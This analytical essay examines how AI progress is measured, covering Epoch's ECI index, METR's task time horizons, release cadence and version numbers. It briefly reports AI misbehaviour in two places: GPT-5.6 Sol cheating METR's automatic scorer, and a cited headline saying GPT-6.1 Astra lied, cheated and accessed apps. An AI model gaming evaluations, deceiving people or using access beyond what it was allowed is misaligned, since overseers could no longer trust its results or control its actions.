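*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from the equivalent of about 8 ECI points a year to about 16. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the paper's threshold for an acceleration, which was a doubling. The paper also tested the detection method on simulated data. When simulated progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When nothing had changed, it still produced a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions.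 A break found this way therefore needs support from other evidence. The 2024 break has some, since METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year, but a few strong releases in one season would not be enough evidence on their own.

### The pace since 2024

Since the first reasoning models, the highest score on the ECI has risen at an almost constant rate. It rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. The flagships that OpenAI and Anthropic released in July 2026 scored slightly below Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra then raised the record to 166 in early September, which keeps the average gain since GPT-5 at 14.9 points a year.

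These figures are less precise than they look. The rate since GPT-5 could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year, given Fable 5's interval. The index is good evidence that the pace of progress has neither halved nor doubled since August 2025, but it cannot rule out a 25% speedup or slowdown, which would matter a good deal if it lasted several years.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists two more flagship releases that month, Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. If top scores had kept rising 14 or 15 points a year since GPT-5, they would reach about 168 or 169 by mid-November. A score in that range would therefore be a record but not a sign that progress had changed pace. Even a score of 172 would be only weak evidence of acceleration, because the intervals are about six points wide.

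### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves used four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch built from individual questions in several tests, including FrontierMath and a mock high-school olympiad qualifier. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets.

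In the curve formulas below, *t* is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are parameters fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for each kind of model | Can differ between the two, with a jump |
| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two that meet | Changes at most once |
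| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at time *t*₀ |

Epoch judged the curves by their predictions because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data. For the ECI, it used expanding-window cross-validation. It first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out. Epoch calculated the errors over several periods but chose in advance to rely mainly on the six months after each cut-off,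 because a shorter period would hardly count as forecasting and a longer one would leave too few tests.

It also prepared the data in four ways to check whether the result depended on which releases were counted. One version drew a line between successive records and took a value for every day, because a burst of frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

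The reasoning split made the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. It showed reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models after their initial jump. Several of the faster-than-linear curves predicted almost as well, and the best predictor sometimes changed when Epoch removed one observation at a time, or a block of days in the daily versions. Epoch concluded that the data were not sufficient to determine a precise growth rate.

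Six months is too short to tell these curves apart. If the frontier is rising at 15 points a year and that rate increases by 3 points a year every year, the pace will double in five years. Yet after six months the frontier would be only 0.4 points higher than on a straight line, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, which cross-validation does not remove. Epoch chose the candidate curves in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. The result is good evidence about what happened in 2024, but much weaker evidence that the same two lines will predict the next change.

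WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting it best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests the format may be responsible, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and developers have not focused recent RL on working under such limits. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

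If Epoch's first explanation is right, the WeirdML exception fits poorly with the common account that progress sped up wherever software can check the answers. WeirdML consists of automatically scored programming tasks, so progress on it should have sped up too. The acceleration may be narrower, covering mainly the kinds of work and working conditions that developers train for. One short series cannot establish this, but it is a reason to be careful about extending the result to work that looks even less like the training tasks.

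### How far to trust the scale

According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This depends on the logistic curve and on the chain of overlapping tests. Hardly any benchmark can usefully compare a model from early 2023 with one from late 2026, because it will be too hard for the first or too easy for the second. The gap between them is therefore the sum of many smaller gaps measured on different tests, and an error in linking old tests to new ones could look like a change in the pace of progress.

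As an outside check on the scale, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that the scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. This makes the scale less arbitrary than it might seem, but it shows only that the two measures space models similarly, and METR's tasks are mostly software work.

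The mix of skills the index measures has also shifted. The older benchmarks in the Rosetta data include tests of everyday common sense, such as HellaSwag and PIQA, and of general knowledge, such as TriviaQA. Many of the newer ones involve programming or operating a computer. Of the five benchmarks that Epoch ran itself for the paper, three were in mathematics and one was in programming. RL works best in these subjects, so part of the acceleration since 2024 may reflect tests that increasingly resemble what developers train for. An index with more tests of skills such as negotiation or editorial judgement might have shown less acceleration.

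The weighting is also partly accidental. The researchers acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. When a model had several results on one benchmark under different settings, they used the highest, so the index can rise because of better harnesses and larger budgets as well as better models. Developers may also publish only their best results, which Epoch AI tries to counter by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

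The index is running short of hard questions at the top of the scale. Its uncertainty intervals have already widened, from 3.2 points for o3 to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Some of the widening occurs because uncertainty about the size of a point adds up as models move away from the two anchors. A shortage of tests in the useful range also widens the intervals, and only new, harder benchmarks can fix that shortage.

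Epoch also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. In an edition with data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, two points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points between the same editions, about as much as the frontier advances in two months. Anyone calculating a trend should therefore take all the scores from one edition, because comparing a new score with one from an old chart can show a small acceleration or slowdown that didn't happen.

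### One number for uneven abilities

A single capability number implies that a model with a higher score should do better on every benchmark, but this fails when people are compared with models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but barely better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank people and these models correctly on both tests, so that version of the index uses four scales.

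A single number summarizes models fairly well because they resemble one another more than they resemble people. In the Rosetta data, the fit explained on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The remaining differences can follow a pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this imbalance in most generations of Anthropic's models, although the math scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within a point of their overall scores.

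Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to calculate such subject scores. Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability from its results in one subject. A mathematics score of 160 means that the model did as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 160.

GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At the recent pace of 14 or 15 points a year, the six-point gap between subjects equals about five months of progress. Someone interested in automated proofs and someone interested in automated programming could therefore reasonably disagree about how far the model is ahead of its predecessors. The gap is less certain than the overall score because a subject score can be based on as few as two benchmarks.

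The subject scores cannot show which subject is improving fastest. Epoch AI warns that its method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If models improved twice as fast in mathematics as in everything else, the general fit would give mathematics tests steeper slopes, so that each point of capability produced a larger rise in scores on those tests. The subject index uses the same slopes, so it would not show the extra progress. It would still show a sudden jump by one model, or one company's models moving from below their overall scores to above them.

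A sharp improvement in hacking could leave the general index almost unchanged, because the index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to produce a cybersecurity score. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that set off the debate about acceleration in the spring of 2026, has a cybersecurity score but no general one.

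## How long a task models can complete

METR expresses its time horizon in hours of skilled human work. Most of the measure's appeal is that anyone can picture this unit, whereas a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. But measuring a time horizon requires finding out how long people need for each task and including tasks that the best models still fail, and both became difficult in 2026.

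### From success rates to hours

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, most of which involve software, such as writing a function or training a classifier. A program scores every attempt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR determines the length of each task. Several software engineers are timed on the task, usually making about four attempts in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

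Each model then attempts the same tasks on its own, usually several times. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, α is the model's overall level, and β is how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve again, with human time as the measure of difficulty. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

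Suppose α and β are both 0.69, with *t* in hours. The odds of success then halve every time the task length doubles.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0.5 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 0.25 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour.

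Real curves can be much flatter. On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That gap implies a β of about 0.4, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only a third. When the curve is this flat, small differences in success rates change the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded 55% of the time instead of 50% on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, its 50% horizon would have been nearly seven hours.

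Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a chart built on it ignores reliability, which he considers the central problem with generative AI. He has a point about the length of the horizon, since the Opus 4.5 curve, taken at face value, puts it at only about two minutes for 95% success. The objection is weaker as a criticism of the trend, because as long as β stays the same, the horizons at 50%, 80% and 95% differ by constant factors and so double at the same pace. Even Witkin, who argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance, grants that models improve at a similar rate on the 80% version.

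Individual releases don't always follow this pattern. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon but about the same 80% horizon as older models. Some of these differences between models are probably noise, though. When a METR researcher fitted one β for all models instead of a separate one for each, the curves predicted held-out results better, and Nguyen and Fithian replicated this.

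### The record since GPT-4

Most of the horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
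| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The series has gaps because METR has limited capacity and, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, may skip a release, so a model's absence is not evidence that it did badly.

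Nobody disputes that the horizon has grown enormously. How fast it is growing depends on where one starts counting, and on which tasks:

| First models counted | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The commonly cited doubling time of about seven months is for 2019 to 2025. If time horizons had kept growing at that pace for a year after Opus 4.5, they would have reached about 19 hours, or half a working week. At the pace since 2024, they would have reached about 93 hours, or more than two working weeks. Starting the trend in 2024 makes it faster, which is consistent with growth having sped up around then. But it also leaves fewer models to fit, and anyone who chooses the start date after seeing the chart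 can choose the steepest part.

METR's change of task suite also affected the trend. In January it expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. This lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. Because estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 became a fifth shorter without any change in the models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and admits that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

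A correction METR made in March 2026 had a smaller effect, reducing the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times in eighteen months. Taking 20% off the last value removes about a third of one doubling, which would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to roughly 94.

### A flat stretch in the scale

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily for most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

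Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth, but their result makes the apparent speed-up in 2024 harder to interpret. GPT-4o was near the bottom of the flat stretch in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well past the top nine months later. In between, the horizon doubled about every 80 days. Some of that speed probably came from the measurement scale, since the models were crossing the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot.

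Measuring from Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoids this problem. Between that model and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. If the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time is 4.3 months. The ECI implies a similar rate. It has risen by about 15 points a year, and five points correspond to roughly one doubling, so the horizon should double about every four months. (The two measures aren't fully independent, because the conversion comes from models that have both scores.) Four months is still considerably faster than seven, so the flat stretch may explain why the 89-day figure is so low, but it can't explain the whole acceleration.

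### How good are the human times?

METR treats the length of each task as known, although it often rests on a few attempts or one expert's judgement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

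If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and on a logarithmic chart the whole line would move up by one doubling without getting steeper. The same reasoning applies to two other complaints. Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the relevant field might be as much as ten times faster. Both complaints are good reasons not to read "12 hours" as 12 hours of an expert's work, but they affect the trend only if the error differs between short and long tasks.

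METR may have used stronger people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. If METR did, the people who did the easy tasks would have needed longer for the long ones than the recorded times, and the true trend is steeper than METR's. Estimated times could bias the trend the other way. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more. If its estimates for the other 26 are too long, the horizons of the newest models are also too long while those of older models are about right, which would look like acceleration.

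### When the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. By then Opus 4.6 was completing many of the rest. In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

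Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and a model's success curve is as flat as Opus 4.5's. If the model solves 10 of the 20, its 50% time horizon is 16 hours. Solving 12 raises the horizon to about 32 hours, solving 14 raises it to 68 hours, and solving 16 raises it to about 170 hours, or more than a month of full-time work. Yet the model was never tested on a task longer than 16 hours. The estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape for longer ones.

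This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon about a year earlier. Growth from one hour to 12 implies a doubling time of just under three and a half months, but the doubling time would be about five months if the horizon were 5 hours and about two months if it were 66. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

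Marcus points out a partial remedy: the suite still has plenty of room if models must succeed 80% of the time. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, well inside the range of METR's tasks. But 4 hours is only two doublings short of 16, so at four months per doubling, the stricter standard would have given METR about eight more months. It also gives faulty tasks more influence.

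In June 2026 METR ran into another problem: GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, getting a pass from the scoring program without doing the task as intended. METR estimated its time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those attempts. The 11-hour estimate must come from counting them as failures, which gives the lowest possible result. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly behind Opus 4.6, a model from February. By the highest estimate, it was more than four doublings ahead, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. METR did not regard any of these estimates as robust.

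Some forecasters work around the shortage of tasks by converting index scores into horizons. Naam describes a chart in which Todd uses Anthropic's AECI to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that the old relationship between index points and hours holds in a range where nobody has been able to check it. A horizon calculated from an index also isn't independent evidence that the index is right.

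### A separate series for hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own series of time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it reports that its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, which raises yearly growth from just under threefold to almost sixfold. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend.

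The series comes from a different organisation and uses different tasks, in an area the ECI hardly covers, so it makes the speed-up in METR's data less likely to be a quirk of METR's suite. It is weaker evidence that growth is still speeding up. When analysts refit a single line after a few strong releases, the slope of the whole line rises, even if those releases were only a one-time jump. The models above the line may also be a one-time jump.

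Hacking is also easy to score, since an attack either gets into the target system or doesn't. Both series therefore cover the kind of work that suits RL best. Epoch AI warned that the speed-up it found might not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify, and AISI's result doesn't show whether it does.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers the skills needed for AI research, which are also "getting harder to measure", according to the full title. The new suite, TH2, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America. In the update, the estimated length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth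 in a year.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months is much shorter than the seven months for 2019 to 2025, but longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) that METR gave in January for the period since 2024. The second difference is not enough to infer a slowdown, because the earlier change of task suite shifted one of METR's doubling times by about as much, a fifth, with no change in the models. The new figure is also close to the 3.7-month doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. The simplest reading is that the horizon has doubled every three and a half to four months since early 2025, with no clear change of pace.

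The longer tasks solve one problem but make human times harder to measure. For a task that takes a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, METR's usual four attempts would take 640 hours of skilled labour to produce one data point. Human times for the longest tasks therefore mostly have to be estimated, and if the error grows with task length, it would distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of AI difficulty against human time alongside any horizon, especially when a suite expands to longer tasks. The plot would show any other flat stretch, for example between 40 and 200 hours.

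METR's update also includes its own capability index, the MCI. Earlier that month, METR had based its assessment of Anthropic partly on the company's own index, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

### Tasks that need judgement

The original suite left out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks need little value judgement because a program has to score the results. They involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require using a limited resource well, and few punish mistakes. OpenAI has found a large gap of this kind in its own work, where agents completed only 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October.

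In the November update, METR tried to measure judgement directly. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its researchers then scored. This is a realistic test of research skill, because a poor evaluation can look competent until somebody tries to learn something from it. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

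Models did get better at evaluation design, however. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than real usefulness to METR, or the two findings would contradict each other.

These results are decent evidence that models' judgement lags behind their programming, but they can't show whether the gap is growing. Two verbal grades a year apart don't give a rate of improvement, let alone a change in the rate, because the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be small or large and can't be converted into human time. More data may not help much, since each score requires an expert and experts can disagree about what makes an evaluation good. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish. The computer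 scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

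## What the pace of model releases shows

Few people outside the field follow an index or a time horizon. They notice that a new model has come out, and they judge progress by how soon it followed the last one and how much better it seems. Each impression is only half of a product:

yearly gain = average gain per record × records per year

A record here is a release that scored higher on the ECI than every earlier release. The equation is true by definition, because the number of records cancels out. The numbers come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table.

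| Period | Days | Records | Gain per record | Records per year | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 464 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | 180 | 2 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 26 |
| o1 to Claude Fable 5 | 539 | 11 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 13 |

The four records of the first period added 3.8 points in total, and the eleven of the last period added 19.8. Progress was more than four times as fast in the last period because records came more than twice as often and each added nearly twice as many points on average.

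The short middle period contains the jump to reasoning models. After that period, the average gain per record fell by more than two-thirds, while records became almost twice as frequent. The Decoder describes this change as faster but smaller jumps. The same records look like a severe slowdown if judged only by the size of the gains, and like an acceleration if judged only by their frequency.

OpenAI's releases in early 2026 show that the size of a step can depend on when a company chooses to release its models. Between GPT-5.2 Pro in December and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, the record rose by 6.6 points in three steps of 1.2, 2.3 and 3.2. The single step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, which began the era of reasoning models, was also 6.6 points. If OpenAI had skipped the two releases in between, GPT-5.5 Pro would have looked like an equally large leap, although the frontier in April would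 have been the same.

The company's pace also stayed much the same when it changed its schedule. Between GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI released a new numbered model about every 40 days, and the average gain was 2.3 points. From April to the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, it released one about every 66 days, and the average gain was 3.7. Both come to roughly 20 points a year. (That is faster than the frontier as a whole, mainly because GPT-5.1 was no better than GPT-5 had been three months earlier.)

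A minor upgrade is therefore weak evidence of saturation, and monthly releases are weak evidence of acceleration. For example, Epoch's table lists twelve models that eight developers released in July 2026, but none beat the record Claude Fable 5 had set in June.

### Why companies release so often

Pretraining a new base model takes months and a great deal of hardware. RL can start from an existing base model, and the developer can stop at almost any point, test the result and sell it. Several observers suspected in 2025 that GPT-5 had been made largely through RL on a base model not much better than earlier ones, though OpenAI discloses too little about its training for outsiders to check. A company that works this way can turn one long training programme into four or five products, each a little better than the last.

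Competition also affects release dates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the ECI record on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took it back with GPT-5.2 Pro, released 23 days later. AFP's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) linked the launch to that rivalry. Three weeks is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so Google's launch may have brought the release forward but can hardly have produced most of the improvement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that timing was deliberate, but companies can easily move a launch date by a few weeks for such reasons.

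Selling models in several sizes further increases the number of releases. GPT-5.6 was three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with ECI scores from 161 down to 156. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. This helps explain why two writers disagreed about the company's pace within four weeks. On 3 September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as falling behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. On 29 September, Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, counted all three GPT-6 models and wrote that OpenAI was releasing models "at breakneck speed".

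Some releases mainly lower the price. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. That reduction could decide whether a business that needs to run a model all day uses it at all, but it doesn't count towards a model's ECI score.

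### What a version number means

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Companies choose their own version numbers, and no rule ties those numbers to a measured gain, even though a new whole number also suggests a leap.

| Change of version | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|
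| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | About 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | About 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 3.9 |

The size of the score gain between releases clearly doesn't follow the version numbering. Anthropic's gain from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was as large as OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 to 6, and larger than Anthropic's later gain from 4.8 to 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11 points above GPT-5, although the whole number stayed at 5. The differences are uncertain by a few points, so their exact order could change.

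### The disappointments of 2025

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025, and it cost far more to use than OpenAI's other models. Commentators took it as a sign that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. On the ECI, it scored five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

But GPT-4.5 did well compared with other non-reasoning models. It beat the previous best by 1.8 points and GPT-4o, released nine months earlier, by 8.8. It was also two points above Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models, even though its own score pulls that line up. The critics were right that reasoning models had overtaken it, but the scores don't support the stronger claim that progress without reasoning had stopped. They also don't show whether the improvement was worth what OpenAI spent on it, which is a fairer question to ask about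 pretraining.

The name GPT-5 raised expectations for the model released in August 2025. Peter Wildeford recalled in *GPT-5* that GPT-3 had "smashed" GPT-2 and that GPT-4 had advanced further by passing a bar exam. He judged GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence" by that standard.

On the index, however, GPT-5 beat the previous record, held by o3-pro, by 2.5 points, the third-largest of the eleven increases in the record between o1 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5's score is within a tenth of a point of Epoch's trend line for reasoning models. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was 24 points, compared with about 13 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, though the older scores are uncertain.

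GPT-5 seemed small because most of those 24 points had already come with o1 and o3. For somebody who had used only GPT-4o, GPT-5 was a gain of about 21 points in one day, which fits the rest of Wildeford's subtitle, "a giant leap for normal people".

A company may not be trying to release the best model it can. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, suggested that with GPT-5, OpenAI had wanted to match its competitors using the smallest model possible, undercut Anthropic on price and avoid alarming the public. This is speculation, but any of these motives would make a release a poor guide to what the company could do. The comment was on a post that had moved its forecasts for advanced AI somewhat later. Its author replied that the change came mostly from the whole year's evidence, which is a sounder basis than a single launch, and that GPT-5 had only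 prompted the post.

### How cadence can bend a trend line

A change in release cadence can also mislead people who plot the data carefully. Suppose a company's best model starts at a score of 100 and improves by 12 points a year. The company releases its best model once a year for two years, then every month. On any day, the public frontier is the score of the latest release.

| Year | Releases | Average frontier, flat between releases | Average frontier, interpolated |
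|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 106 |
| 2 | 1 | 112 | 118 |
| 3 | 12 | 129.5 | 130 |
| 4 | 12 | 141.5 | 142 |

In the flat version, the gain is 12 points, then 17.5, then 12 again. Underlying progress did not speed up in the third year. The public frontier was on average six months out of date with yearly releases and about two weeks out of date with monthly ones, so it caught up when the schedule changed. The result looks like a level shift, but an analyst who stopped at year 3 could call it acceleration.

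The last column is based on straight lines between successive releases, a method Epoch AI calls daily interpolation and used in one version of its data. This gives yearly gains of 12, 12 and 12.

Fitting a line to the records themselves overweights periods with many records, because each record counts as one point. Of Epoch's thirteen records by reasoning models, five came in the last 28% of the period. Interpolating daily values between the records gives each day equal weight instead. A line through those values rises about 13.9 points a year, compared with 14.2 for the line through the records, so the current trend is not an artefact of frequent releases.

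Interpolation has two problems. It cannot estimate progress since the latest record, because it needs the next record to draw the line, and that period is usually the one people are arguing about. It also starts from the highest scores, some of which are high by luck. Suppose four models are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 1.5 points. The best of the four will, on average, appear about 1.5 points better than it really is, while a single model would show no such bias. If the number of strong releases rises from one a season to four, the top score will therefore rise by a point or two even if the models are no better.

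### From training to release

Release dates record when a company let the public in, which can be long after the model existed. If this delay were always the same, the public frontier would be a copy of the internal one, shifted to the right, with the same slope. Trouble starts when the delay changes:

public rate = internal rate × (1 − growth of the delay)

The growth of the delay is in years per year, so a delay that lengthens by three months over a year grows by 0.25.

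| Internal pace, points a year | Change in delay over the year | Public pace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | 15 |
| 15 | 3 months longer | 11.3 |
| 15 | 3 months shorter | 18.8 |
| 20 | 3 months longer | 15 |

In the second row, outsiders see progress slow by a quarter, although it has not slowed inside the company. In the last row, the company has sped up by a third, but outsiders see no change. The public pace differs from the internal one only while the delay is changing, so the two match again once the delay is steady, however long it is.

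The choice of date can greatly affect how steady progress looks. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, with results that Wildeford calls well beyond what anyone had anticipated, and released it in April 2025. If o3's ECI score is dated to the demonstration, the frontier rises 17 points in the second half of 2024 and only 3 in the seven and a half months before GPT-5, which looks like a burst followed by a near-stall. When the same models are plotted by release date, they lie close to a straight line.

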